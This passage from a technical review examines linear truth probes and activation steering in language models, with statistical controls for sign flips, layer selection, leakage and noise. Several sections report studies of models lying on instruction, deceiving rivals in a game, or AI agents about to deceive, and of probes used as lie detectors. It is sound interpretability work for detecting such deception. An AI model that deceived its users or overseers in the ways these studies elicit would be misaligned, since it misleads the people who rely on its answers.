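| Harmful statement | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |

The results are almost identical even though the preferences are opposite. Exchanging the safe and harmful values doesn't change either formula. These measures can therefore show whether a probe scores opposing statements coherently, but they can't show which side it favours or determine its sign.

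Sadiekh and colleagues applied the method to 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters. As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed PC by 0.274 and CI by 0.322 on average. Switching from negated pairs to reworded ones changed them by only 0.030 and 0.073. The measures depend on negation, but the control removes both the word "not" and its meaning, so it can't show which one matters.

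### The cost of always taking the larger value

When a probe's sign is arbitrary, it is common to report max(AUROC, 1 − AUROC), but this hides real inversions. Vicidomini's AUROC of 0.079 would become 0.921, and the affirmative probe would appear to work on negated statements when it ranks them backwards. Anyone who used it as a lie detector on those statements would get the wrong answer most of the time.

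It also raises the score that a useless probe can expect. If chance scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, their average distance from 0.5 is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ. The expected value of the larger AUROC is therefore

0.5 + 0.8 × 0.061 = 0.55

for 45 true and 45 false statements. About 5% of useless probes would reach 0.62. With 250 of each, the expected value is 0.52, so the problem is worst for small datasets.

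Choosing the best layer as well raises chance further. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examines studies that do both. They look for a direction that represents whether a model is being tested, and give each model the score

max over layers of |AUROC − 0.5|

Two models with AUROCs of 0.8 and 0.2 get the same score of 0.3, even if the direction means opposite things in them. Many directions can also separate the test data by writing style, because the "testing" examples are artificial multiple-choice questions and the "deployment" examples are real user requests. Noël found that directions built to contain no information about testing still reproduced a substantial part of the published scores. Such a score should therefore be compared with that of a control direction scored the same way, because 0 is far too low a baseline.

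### When the sign is close to a coin toss

A sign chosen from labels can be wrong. Suppose the sign is set by majority vote over 60 training pairs. If the true sentence has the higher score in 70% of all such pairs, the vote gives the wrong sign in fewer than one in a thousand samples, but if the share is 52%, it does so in about 38% of them.

Vicidomini had this problem when fitting separate truth axes to eight relations, such as continents and mother tongues. The labels within each relation set the sign of its axis. Vicidomini drew six new samples of 60 pairs per relation for a Qwen model and compared each table of cosines with a reference table. The absolute values hardly changed, but with signs included, three of the six tables correlated negatively with the reference (−0.42, −0.26 and −0.21).

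Reversing two or three axes in each of these tables restored positive correlations of 0.46, 0.59 and 0.73. So few reversals are enough because each axis appears in many cosines. Eight axes have 28 pairwise cosines. Reversing two axes changes the sign of 12 of them, and reversing three changes the sign of 15.

Even with a larger sample of 888 pairs per relation, the correlation between two model families was only 0.233. The axis for country of origin had flipped, and leaving it out raised the correlation to 0.621.

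Vicidomini first tried to choose the sign of each axis so that it agreed with an axis fitted to all the relations together. But this pooled axis was nearly the same as the one for continents (cosine 0.99), so the continents relation alone would have determined the sign of all the others.

### Letting the axes vote

Vicidomini's next solution, the spectral consensus rule, uses all the relations at once. Let C be the table of cosines between the axes. Its leading eigenvector u is the vector of length 1 that makes

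uᵀCu = the sum of uᵢuⱼCᵢⱼ over all i and j

as large as possible. It has one entry for each axis. The sum is large when axes with a positive cosine have entries of the same sign, and axes with a negative cosine have entries of opposite signs. The rule reverses every axis whose entry is negative. Since u also has a free sign, the rule chooses the one that makes most entries positive.

One might worry that such a rule could create agreement between any set of axes. It can't, because some facts about their signs don't depend on orientation. Let sᵢ be −1 if the rule reverses axis i and 1 if it doesn't. Each cosine Cᵢⱼ then becomes sᵢsⱼCᵢⱼ. Multiplying the cosines around a triangle of three axes gives

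(sᵢsⱼCᵢⱼ)(sⱼsₖCⱼₖ)(sₖsᵢCₖᵢ) = CᵢⱼCⱼₖCₖᵢ

because each s appears twice and its square is 1. Here is an invented triangle with cosines of 0.5, 0.4 and −0.3.

| Reversed axis | A and B | B and C | C and A | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −0.06 |
| A | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.06 |
| B | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.06 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.3 | −0.06 |

These are all the possibilities, since reversing two axes gives the same cosines as reversing the third. The product of the cosines is always negative, so at least one of them must be negative. With no axis reversed, u is about (0.60, 0.76, 0.25). All its entries are positive, so the rule reverses no axes. From any other orientation, the rule returns to the same cosines, with the two larger ones positive and the smallest negative.

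Vicidomini calls the share of triangles with a negative product the frustration of a table. Random signs would give a frustration of about 50%. In the later tables, which have 33 relations, frustration ranges from 1.7% to 30.5% across 14 models, so the relations' relative signs are much more consistent than chance would predict.

The rule can still be unstable. If the two largest eigenvalues of C, λ₁ and λ₂, are close together, a small change in the data can change u and the signs with it. Vicidomini therefore reports (λ₁ − λ₂)/λ₁, which lies between 0.63 and 0.92 for these models but is only 0.15 for the triangle above.

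The rule can also make the axes agree by pointing one of them away from truth. Suppose two language axes have a cosine of 0.5, and the continent axis has cosines of −0.4 and −0.3 with them. The product of the three cosines is positive, so the rule can make them all positive by reversing the continent axis. But if reliable labels had set the original signs, the negative cosines showed that a truth direction for languages ranks statements about continents backwards, and the reversal would erase that finding. The rule is suitable for comparing how axes are arranged in different models, but classifying statements still requires labels for each relation.

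The sign problem did not return in the later experiments. But Vicidomini had adopted the rule and also changed the number of relations, the sample sizes and the sentence endings, so we can't credit the improvement to the rule alone.

### A procedure for signs

1. Choose the orientation on training data, once for each probe, before looking at any test scores. An unsupervised method needs a small labelled set for this, separate from the test set.
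2. Repeat the fit on resampled training pairs. If the end labelled "true" often changes, report the axis as unsigned.
3. Report a signed AUROC as it comes out, even below 0.5. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which compares ways of detecting errors, declares in advance which end of each score should indicate an error. It treats values below 0.5 as a failure to predict errors, but a value far below 0.5 would be an inversion.
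4. For an unsigned axis, report the larger AUROC together with its chance level. To find that level, shuffle the labels and repeat the whole analysis, including the choice of sign and layer.
5. When comparing conditions, apply one unchanged probe to all of them before fitting new ones.
6. If a signed AUROC is far below 0.5, list the other labels that matched truth in the training data. Score the same probe against each of them on statements where they differ from truth, then add such statements to the training data and refit. For negation, this means adding sentences with "not".

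## Other controls on claims about the geometry of truth

Even when a probe has the right sign, its high AUROC may come from a single word or a lucky choice of layer, and a large angle between two directions may be mostly noise. Several published results have had such problems.

### The answer word

An activation at the answer word encodes which word it is, so Vicidomini ended every sentence with a full stop. All the statements then get the same score at layer 0, so any AUROC other than 0.500 at that layer means that the probe is reading the answer word or the code has an error.

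Without the full stop, the AUROC at layer 0 averaged 0.534 and ranged from 0.480 to 0.549 across the six models. That is a small leak, since the AUROC of a probe at chance has a standard deviation of 0.026 when tested on 250 pairs. Removing the full stop had a much larger effect on the claim about dimensions. It reduced the full probe's average advantage over the single axis from 0.094 to 0.016, with no advantage in one model and a negative one in another. Anyone who left out the full stop would have concluded that truth is one-dimensional in nearly every model.

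Vicidomini attributes this to the answer word, which is said to occupy a single direction in the input vectors. If so, the word alone should separate true from false well at layer 0, but it barely does. Perhaps the signal for whether an answer was expected is clearest at the answer itself and lies closer to one line.

In later layers, attention can bring information about the answer word to the full stop. To control for this, a researcher can test the probe on answer words absent from its training data, or make each word equally common in true and false sentences, as Marks and Tegmark did with countries.

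### The best of 29 layers

Qwen2.5-1.5B has 29 layers to choose from, counting layer 0, and the best of 29 useless probes will look better than chance. Vicidomini measured this effect with a permutation null:

1. Swap the true and false labels at random within each pair.
2. Rerun the whole analysis at every layer.
3. Record the highest AUROC from any layer.
4. Repeat 200 times.

If k of the B shuffled runs reach the observed score, the estimated p-value is

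p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

For the 45 pairs of common facts, the 200 shuffled runs averaged 0.588, and 95% of them were below 0.664. None reached the observed 0.938, so p is 1/201, or about 0.005, the lowest value possible with 200 shuffles.

Shuffling the labels at only one layer would make the significance threshold too low. With 45 pairs, about 95% of useless probes at a single layer score below 0.60, so a best-layer score of 0.63 would look significant even though it is quite ordinary for a scan across layers. The average of 0.588 is about what would be expected from the best of eight independent layers. The effective number of independent layers is below 29 because neighbouring layers have similar activations.

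The test shows that there is a signal, but it doesn't correct the 0.938 for the choice of layer. To correct for that, a researcher has to choose the layer on separate data. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) chose the layer using 20% of their held-out examples and reported accuracy on the other 80%.

Shuffling the labels also breaks their link to everything else in the sentences. If false sentences contain rarer words, a probe that detects rare words will pass the test easily.

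### Keeping pairs together

Cross-validation divides the data into parts called folds, fits the probe on all but one, and tests it on the one left out. Vicidomini keeps both sentences of each pair in the same fold. Otherwise the probe might be trained on "The Sun is a star" and tested on "The Sun is a planet", whose activation is nearly the same.

Leaks of this kind usually raise scores, but with minimal pairs they can lower them. The sentence most similar to the test sentence has the opposite label, so a classifier that copies the label of its nearest neighbour would be wrong. Splitting pairs across folds could therefore push the AUROC below 0.5, which would look like a sign flip. Paraphrases have the same label as the original, so splitting them raises the score. Keeping every version of a fact, including its negations, in one fold prevents both problems.

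### An axis that contains what it measures

Another artefact made feed-forward blocks appear to reverse their role just after the layer where the truth axis worked best. Vicidomini fitted the axis at that layer, then measured whether each layer's attention and feed-forward outputs pushed true statements towards the true or false end of the axis. In 13 of 14 models, the feed-forward output pushed them towards the true end at that layer and towards the false end one layer later.

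Vicidomini then fitted the axis at other layers. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each number is the feed-forward output's average projection for true statements minus its average projection for false ones, in standard deviations.

| Axis fitted at block | Same block | Next block | Same block, axis fitted before the feed-forward output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | +0.61 | −0.79 | −0.63 |
| 15 | +0.57 | −0.82 | −0.41 |
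| 17 | +0.52 | −0.73 | −0.78 |

The reversal always appeared one block after the block where the axis was fitted, so it was unrelated to the peak. In artificial data with a real reversal at one block, the reversal stayed at that block no matter where the axis was fitted.

The last column shows what went wrong. Let G be the average difference between true and false activations before the feed-forward block, and F the difference that the block adds. An axis fitted after the block points roughly along G + F, and the projection of F onto it is proportional to

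F·(G + F) = F·G + |F|²

The term |F|² is always positive. If G = (3, 0) and F = (−1, 2), then F·G is −3, so the block opposes the existing direction. But |F|² is 5, so the total is +2 and the block appears to support truth. Fitting the axis before the feed-forward output is added to the sum removes this term, and all three values in the table become negative.

The same objection applies to attention. An axis fitted at that point already contains the attention output, so Vicidomini's values for attention, from +1.04 to +1.56 in this model, are probably too high. An axis from an earlier block contains neither output. Attention still mostly supports that axis and the feed-forward output mostly opposes it, which is better evidence for the pattern.

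### Rotation or erosion

In TinyLlama-1.1B, the AUROC for reading truth from the activations falls from a peak of 0.748 to 0.574 within three blocks. The feed-forward blocks might be eroding the difference between true and false by subtracting from it along the truth axis, or rotating it by adding something in another direction. For example, if the difference is (2, 0) and a block adds (0, 3), the difference rotates by 56 degrees, but its projection onto the original axis is still 2.

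Vicidomini separated the two by splitting the feed-forward output f into a part along the axis v and a perpendicular part:

f = (f·v)v + f⊥

If erosion is real, removing the first part and letting the model continue should improve the reading on the old axis. The AUROC rose in 17 of 18 interventions, by an average of 0.014. Removing a random direction instead changed it by −0.0001 on average.

This is fair evidence that some erosion occurs, though the 18 interventions aren't independent because they come from only six models. The random control is also weak. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, a random direction contains on average 1/2,048 of a vector's squared length, so removing it hardly changes anything. A stricter control would remove a part of the output that is equally large but unrelated to truth.

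Erosion of about 0.01 per block can't explain most of a fall like TinyLlama's. Rotation also contributes. When Vicidomini switched off the feed-forward output for three blocks of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the AUROC rose from 0.712 to 0.757 on the old axis and to 0.815 on a refitted one, so more than half of the recovered signal lay in a new direction. In three models, removing only the perpendicular part f⊥ at the block after the peak lowered the later AUROC by 0.021 to 0.033. Since f⊥ can't directly affect the projection, later blocks must convert some of it back into a signal along the axis.

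### How noise makes directions look perpendicular

A fitted direction is an estimate, and errors in two estimates make the angle between them look larger than it is. Suppose that two researchers estimate the same direction t from different samples, and each estimate has a cosine of 0.7 with t:

u₁ = 0.7 t + 0.71 e₁

u₂ = 0.7 t + 0.71 e₂

Here e₁ and e₂ are independent errors of length 1, perpendicular to t. In a space with thousands of dimensions they are also almost perpendicular to each other, so u₁·u₂ is about 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The two estimates are therefore about 61 degrees apart, even though they estimate the same direction. As the estimates get noisier, their cosine approaches that of two unrelated directions, which is typically within 0.016 of zero in 4,096 dimensions.

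Armstrong and colleagues computed directions for correct answers to questions about school science (ARC), academic subjects (MMLU) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), mostly from 50 examples each. The cosines between different tasks' directions were mostly below 0.17, and the researchers concluded that models use independent subspaces for different notions of correctness. They didn't report how well two estimates of the same task's direction agree.

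Their published signal-to-noise ratios allow a rough calculation. The ratio divides the length of the average difference by its standard deviation in a typical dimension. But averaging N random vectors with d dimensions also leaves some length, which gives a ratio of √(d/N) with no signal at all. If S is the reported ratio, two independent estimates should have a cosine of about

1 − (d/N) / S²

| Model | Reported ratio | Ratio from noise alone | Expected cosine, same task | Largest cosine between tasks |
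|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.1 | 6.4 | 0.38 | under 0.16 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 9.0 | 5.5 | 0.62 | under 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10.1 | 6.8 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2 | 9.1 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14.9 | 8.5 | 0.68 | 0.31 |

Llama-3.1-8B, which Armstrong and colleagues describe as having the cleanest separation, also has the noisiest direction. These figures are for ARC only. The directions for other tasks may be noisier still, and the MMLU direction probably is, because each subject has only 10 to 30 examples for fitting. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the ARC direction improved accuracy on MMLU biology by 20.4 percentage points over the model's own probabilities, while the direction fitted to MMLU gave no improvement. This would be odd if the ARC direction were truly unrelated to the task.

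The cosines between tasks are lower than noise in the ARC estimates alone would explain, so the directions probably do differ, but "orthogonal" is too strong. A split-half ceiling would settle how much they differ. A researcher divides each task's examples into two halves, fits a direction to each half, and takes the cosine r between them. For tasks A and B, the highest cosine one can expect is √(r_A r_B), the same correction that Vicidomini applied to tables of cosines. In the example with 0.7, the ceiling is 0.49, so an observed cosine of 0.49 would mean perfect agreement. (Directions fitted to all the data are less noisy than those fitted to half, so this ceiling is slightly too low.)

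### Simpler things a probe could learn

A probe with thousands of weights can sometimes memorise its task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to label words as nouns, verbs and so on from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. In the control task, they gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's label. Their measure, selectivity, is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

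| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The linear probe and the neural network probe are equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network probe could have reached that accuracy largely by memorising. This is one reason to prefer linear probes for truth.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels create a task unlike natural language, on which a probe that only memorises does best. Selectivity therefore measures how easily a probe memorises words, and is weak evidence of what it has learned on the real task.

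A control can target a particular shortcut instead. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work when copied into another run. Earlier activations work more often, so a probe could succeed by detecting position. One control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position, which keeps the link between position and label but removes any others. The probes' AUROC was higher than the control's by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. A similar control for truth probes could shuffle labels among sentences with the same answer word.

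Another control is to compare activations with simple baselines. In one task in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), the label depends on whether an identifier exists in a fixed database. A baseline that used only the identity of the identifier reached an AUROC of 0.983 with Qwen. Adding activations to a baseline built from the model's output improved the AUROC by only 0.002 for Qwen and 0.004 for Llama, compared with 0.029 and 0.060 on multiple-choice questions. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that activations predict whether an answer is correct at most about 3 percentage points better than prompt features do, a difference within the noise.

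Rewording the test sentences shows whether a direction depends on phrasing. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), an "honesty direction" has an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on questions phrased like the training data, but only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases. The drop could mean that the information is gone or has moved to another direction.

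Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, retrained their probes on altered text to test whether the information itself had become harder to read or the original probes had just failed to transfer. They added typos, changed the word order to imitate Yoda, and translated statements into French and Spanish. Even the retrained probes separated true from false less well as the text became less like ordinary writing, including on questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form, so the information itself had become harder to read. But a typo in a name can also stop the model from recognising what the statement is about, which is a different failure from not representing whether it is true.

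### Falsehoods that a model would actually write

Template datasets often contain absurd falsehoods, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion." A probe can do well on these by detecting that a sentence is strange. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama 2-7B and OPT-6.7B, using the lie detector that Levinstein and Herrmann had also rebuilt.

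First they made the false statements more plausible. For each fact, they tried every wrong ending in the dataset and kept those that produced a sentence with perplexity less than 10% above that of the true sentence. They dropped facts whose true version the model found unlikely. At layer 16 of Llama 2-7B, probes trained on the original data were 83% accurate on similar statements and 74% accurate on the new ones. For animals, accuracy fell from 79% to 58%. The implausibility of the original false statements therefore explains some of the probes' success, but not all of it, since the model often found the new false sentences more likely than the true ones.

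Servedio and colleagues then tested sentences the models had written themselves. They asked each model trivia questions ten times and kept the questions it answered correctly about half the time. Even probes trained on such answers averaged only 59% accuracy for Llama and 58% for OPT. One probe rated "Roquefort cheese is made from cow's milk" as more likely true than the correct version with sheep's milk.

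This result casts doubt on using truth probes as lie detectors, but the selection of questions makes it look worse than it would be in ordinary use. A model that answers correctly half the time may have little information about which answer is right, so a probe may have little to find. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, labelled the answers, and any mistakes it made would lower the measured accuracy further. A fuller test would group questions by how often the model answers them correctly and report the probe's accuracy for each group.

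### Summary of the controls

| Artefact | Symptom | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The probe reads the answer word | AUROC at layer 0 differs from 0.500 | End sentences with a full stop, and test on new answer words |
| Choice of the best layer | A modest peak in a scan of many layers | Repeat the whole scan with shuffled labels, and choose the layer on separate data |
| Related sentences in different folds | Scores that are too high, or below 0.5 for minimal pairs | Keep all versions of a fact in one fold |
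| The axis contains the output it measures | The effect moves when the axis comes from another layer | Fit the axis before that output joins the sum |
| Confusion of rotation with erosion | An output points against the axis after the peak | Remove the parallel and perpendicular parts separately, with a control of equal size |
| Noise in fitted directions | Cosines near zero from few examples | Compare with a split-half ceiling |
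| Surface features | A simple baseline does nearly as well, or rewording breaks the probe | Shuffle labels within groups that share the feature, and retrain on reworded text |
| Implausible falsehoods | High accuracy on templates and low accuracy on the model's own text | Match true and false statements for likelihood, and test on text the model wrote |

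## Whether models use the direction or the angle

A probe can find information that a model never uses. To test whether a model uses a direction or an angle, researchers change the activations and check whether the model's answers change. In Marks and Tegmark's experiments the answers did change, but the direction that best separates true from false statements is not always the one that changes the answers most.

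For example, in the game where a model lies to rivals about a secret bit, a probe trained on both ally and rival trials predicts the true bit better than one trained on ally trials alone. Jayabahu pushed the activations of Gemma-2-9B along each probe's direction at layer 32. On rival trials where the bit was 1, the share of truthful answers rose from 16% to 93% over the range of pushes along the ally-only probe's direction, but only from 37% to 52% along the other probe's direction. Similarly, Ying and colleagues found that their general direction steers worse than most specific ones.

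In a version where Qwen2.5-14B had to infer the bit, pushing along the stronger direction made the answer "1" more likely whether or not it was true, so it didn't make the model more honest. Truthful answers rose from 53% to 69% when the bit was 1, but fell from 19% to 11% when the bit was 0.

An intervention that leaves the answers unchanged can also mislead. When Jayabahu removed the better probe's direction, the model behaved as before, but a new probe still recovered the bit perfectly from the remaining activations, so the experiment can't show that the model doesn't use the bit.

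Replacing a whole activation often changes a model's answers when pushing along a single direction doesn't. In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a probe could read the right answers to questions about cause and effect from the models' activations almost perfectly, but the models' own Yes/No answers were right 35% to 53% of the time. Pushing along the readable direction had no detectable effect on the answers, while copying in the whole activation from a matched question corrected 57% of the wrong ones. Replacing the outputs of attention heads gives similar results. In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) replaced the outputs of 46 heads to make a model answer honestly despite an instruction to lie, and Yang and colleagues produced lies by the reverse operation. But these replacements change everything the activations contain, so they don't show which direction or angle matters.

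### Inference-Time Intervention

An early method for making models more truthful came from Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They worked with LLaMA-7B and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. They trained a separate linear probe on the output of every attention head. Many of these probes did no better than chance, but the best was 83.3% accurate. They kept the most accurate heads, 48 in their preferred setting, and changed each one's output x to

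x + ασθ

where θ is the head's truth direction, σ is the standard deviation of its outputs along θ, and α sets the strength. They repeated this for every token of the answer.

The main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't do well by always replying "I have no comment". The last column shows how much the edit changed the model's predictions on ordinary web text.

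| Direction added | Truthful × informative | Multiple choice | Change in predictions (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% | 25.7% | 0 |
| Random | 31.2% | 25.8% | 0.02 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 33.4% | 26.2% | 0.06 |
| Probe weights | 34.8% | 27.0% | 0.06 |
| Difference of means | 42.3% | 28.8% | 0.27 |

The difference of means steers the model better than the probe's weights do, as Marks and Tegmark also found in their 13B model. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the method raised the main score from 32.5% to 65.1%.

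The random control is weaker than it looks, because it hardly changed the model's predictions. A random edit that disturbed them as much as the difference of means did would be a fairer comparison. Multiple-choice accuracy rose by only about 3 points, so much of the improvement may come from how the model phrases its answers. But the same edit raised accuracy on three other question sets by 1.5 to 4.7 points, which greater caution alone wouldn't explain.

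Li and colleagues also trained a second probe on the best head, with its direction perpendicular to the first probe's. The second probe still beat chance, and they concluded that truth occupies a subspace rather than a single direction. This doesn't follow, because a perpendicular direction can beat chance even when truth has only one dimension, as in the earlier two-coordinate example.

Researchers still steer models by adding a direction to their activations. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) adds an honesty direction to AI agents when their activations suggest they are about to deceive, which raises the share of honest outcomes from 50.0% to 71.6%. Of 216 runs that had ended in deception, 121 became honest. But adding the direction doesn't always make agents more honest, since 13 of the 48 selected runs that had been honest became deceptive.

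### Searching for a cone

Yu and colleagues looked for several directions that each control a model's true/false judgements. They gave the model simple statements and allowed it to answer only "Yes" or "No". Instead of fitting a direction to labelled activations, they searched for vectors that minimise a loss with three parts:

L = λ₁L_add + λ₂L_ablate + λ₃L_retain

1. L_add is low when adding the vector makes the model answer "Yes" to false statements.
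2. L_ablate is low when removing the vector makes it answer "No" to true statements.
3. L_retain is low when the edit leaves its replies to unrelated instructions almost unchanged.

Yu and colleagues built cones from up to five perpendicular vectors, then drew 64 random combinations from each cone and tested whether they worked too. The table shows how often removing a direction turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

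| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 91.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6% | 45.1% | 67.2% | 78.9% | 65.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 97.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100% | 100% | 53.7% | 43.1% | 27.1% |

In the larger models, many different directions can therefore reverse the answers, but these directions may not represent truth. The search rewards a vector for producing "Yes" when added and "No" when removed, and a direction that only makes the model more likely to say "yes" would meet both criteria. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) lists the words that individual directions promote, including one direction that promotes both "true" and "yes" and suppresses "false".

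Yu and colleagues found the same effects when the allowed answers were "true" and "false", but "true" is also a way of saying yes. A better test would be to ask the model whether each statement is false. For "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", the right answer is then "Yes". Adding a truth direction should change the answer to "No", while adding a "say yes" direction should leave it unchanged.

In Gemma-2-9B, the first axis of each cone has a cosine of 0.12 to 0.23 with the difference of means, and all the others have cosines of less than a hundred-millionth. Unrelated directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.017, so values this much closer to zero suggest that the search forced those axes to be perpendicular to the difference of means. Yu and colleagues instead interpret the near-zero cosines as evidence of additional structure in the model.

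### Adding a vector and rotating a state

Both methods so far add a vector, which changes an activation's angle and its length together. Rotation changes only the angle. Let s be a truth direction of length 1, and let v be the direction of whatever part of the activation h is perpendicular to s, also with length 1. The two edits are

adding: h′ = h + αs

rotating: h′ = |h| (s cos φ + v sin φ)

where α is the amount added and φ is the desired angle from s.

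A state with components 1 along s and 3 perpendicular to it has length 3.16 and lies about 72 degrees from s. Adding 2 along s gives (3, 3), which is 45 degrees from s and has length 4.24. Rotating the original state to 45 degrees gives (2.24, 2.24), which still has length 3.16. The two results lie on the same ray from the origin.

The next block reads them identically, because normalisation divides each state by the root mean square of its entries:

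(3, 3) / 3 = (1, 1)

(2.24, 2.24) / 2.24 = (1, 1)

The block therefore produces the same output in both cases, but the model adds that output to the original, unnormalised state. If the output is (−2, 0), the first state becomes (1, 3), back at 72 degrees, and the second becomes (0.24, 2.24), at 84 degrees. The longer state turns less, so the next block receives a different input in each case.

Doubling the length of every token's activation at one layer has the same effect on the model's predictions as halving everything that later blocks add. A change in length affects the predictions only by changing the weight of the existing state relative to those additions.

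Rotation is convenient because its strength, an angle, is comparable across layers. In Jayabahu's experiments on Gemma-2-9B, the typical length of an activation grew from 83 at layer 8 to 860 at layer 40, so adding a vector of the same length turns a late activation much less than an early one.

In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) rotate every activation within one fixed plane and leave its component perpendicular to that plane unchanged. They point out that older edits are special cases of rotation if the activation's length is held fixed. Adding s turns an activation towards s without passing it, and removing s always leaves the activation at 90 degrees to s. Rotation can continue past s and around the full circle.

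### Rotation on truthfulness benchmarks

*Spherical Steering* (You, Deng and Chen, 2026) rotates activations towards a truth direction computed as a difference of means. It turns each activation through a fraction t of the angle θ between the activation and this direction. A gate sets t separately for each token, so that activations pointing more towards the false end turn further. The gate uses only cos θ, which is the activation's projection onto the truth direction divided by the activation's length, so the method measures truth along a real axis even though it intervenes by rotation.

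The table compares its TruthfulQA results with those of contrastive activation addition, which adds a fixed difference of means. The multiple-choice column counts the questions on which the model gives the highest probability to the correct answer.

| Model | Edit | Multiple choice | Truthful | Informative | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 34.15% | 82.32% | 58.60% | 48.24% |
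| | Addition | 35.99% | 84.63% | 58.67% | 49.66% |
| | Rotation | 49.95% | 82.05% | 66.57% | 54.63% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 35.87% | 83.65% | 88.93% | 74.40% |
| | Addition | 40.16% | 98.99% | 68.63% | 67.95% |
| | Rotation | 48.71% | 88.02% | 88.44% | 77.84% |

Rotation has a large advantage in multiple choice, but the results for free answers are mixed. Llama's answers became more informative but no more truthful. In Qwen, addition produced the most truthful answers but made many of them uninformative.

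Stronger rotation also makes answers less informative. When You et al. increased the strength in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the share of truthful answers rose from 38% to 97%, but the share of informative answers fell from 96% to 12%. The product of the two shares peaked at 54%, at about half the maximum strength.

A later comparison makes the advantage of rotation look less general. In *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on four models. Their own method, COBRAS, also preserves the activation's length, but it calculates a separate direction of movement for each activation from nearby true and false examples. The table gives the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative answers.

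| Model | None | Inference-Time Intervention | Addition | Spherical Steering | COBRAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 29.1% | 32.8% | 37.9% | 37.7% | 40.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 36.9% | 47.3% | 63.2% | 60.8% | 66.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.0% | 53.6% | 61.0% | 63.5% | 68.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.8% | 65.0% | 67.7% | 61.4% | 69.7% |

Spherical Steering beats simple addition in only one of the four models, and in Qwen2.5-7B it does worse than no steering. COBRAS also preserves the length of the activations and does best throughout, so the differences must depend heavily on where and how far each method moves them. Neither comparison has addition and rotation change the activations by the same angle, so neither isolates the effect of length.

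### Separating angle from length

In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) made that comparison in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They first tested rotation's assumption that an activation's length (its norm) contains no information about the concept. They trained linear probes on the raw activations, the same activations rescaled to length 1, and the lengths alone. The TruthfulQA results follow, with the standard deviation of the lengths given as a share of their mean.

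| Model | Raw | Rescaled | Length alone | Variation in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 73.6% | 74.0% | 56.2% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 66.2% | 66.5% | 56.1% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 70.1% | 70.1% | 57.9% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.4% | 80.6% | 51.5% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 81.6% | 81.1% | 53.8% | 6% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 57.6% | 58.4% | 51.7% | 51% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 86.0% | 85.5% | 50.5% | 9% |

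Rescaling the activations hardly lowers accuracy, and length alone predicts truth poorly. But in six of the models, the lengths vary so little that rescaling changes the data very little. Gemma provides a harder test, but its probes barely detect truth even without rescaling. Its results on the sentiment of film reviews are more useful, since rescaling lowered accuracy there only from 75.4% to 74.5%.

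Aparin and Gaintseva then compared rotation with an addition that they adjusted for each token to reach the same angle. The two methods behaved similarly when they turned activations only slightly towards the steering direction, but rotation damaged the model's general abilities much more when they turned activations much further. To isolate the effect of length, Aparin and Gaintseva rotated activations to a fixed angle and then stretched them by 20%. Perplexity here is relative to the unedited model, and the task scores are averages over truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity.

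| Angle from the direction | Perplexity, same length | Perplexity, 20% longer | Task gain, same length | Task gain, 20% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84° | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.6 points | 0.8 points |
| 73° | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.0 points | 6.0 points |
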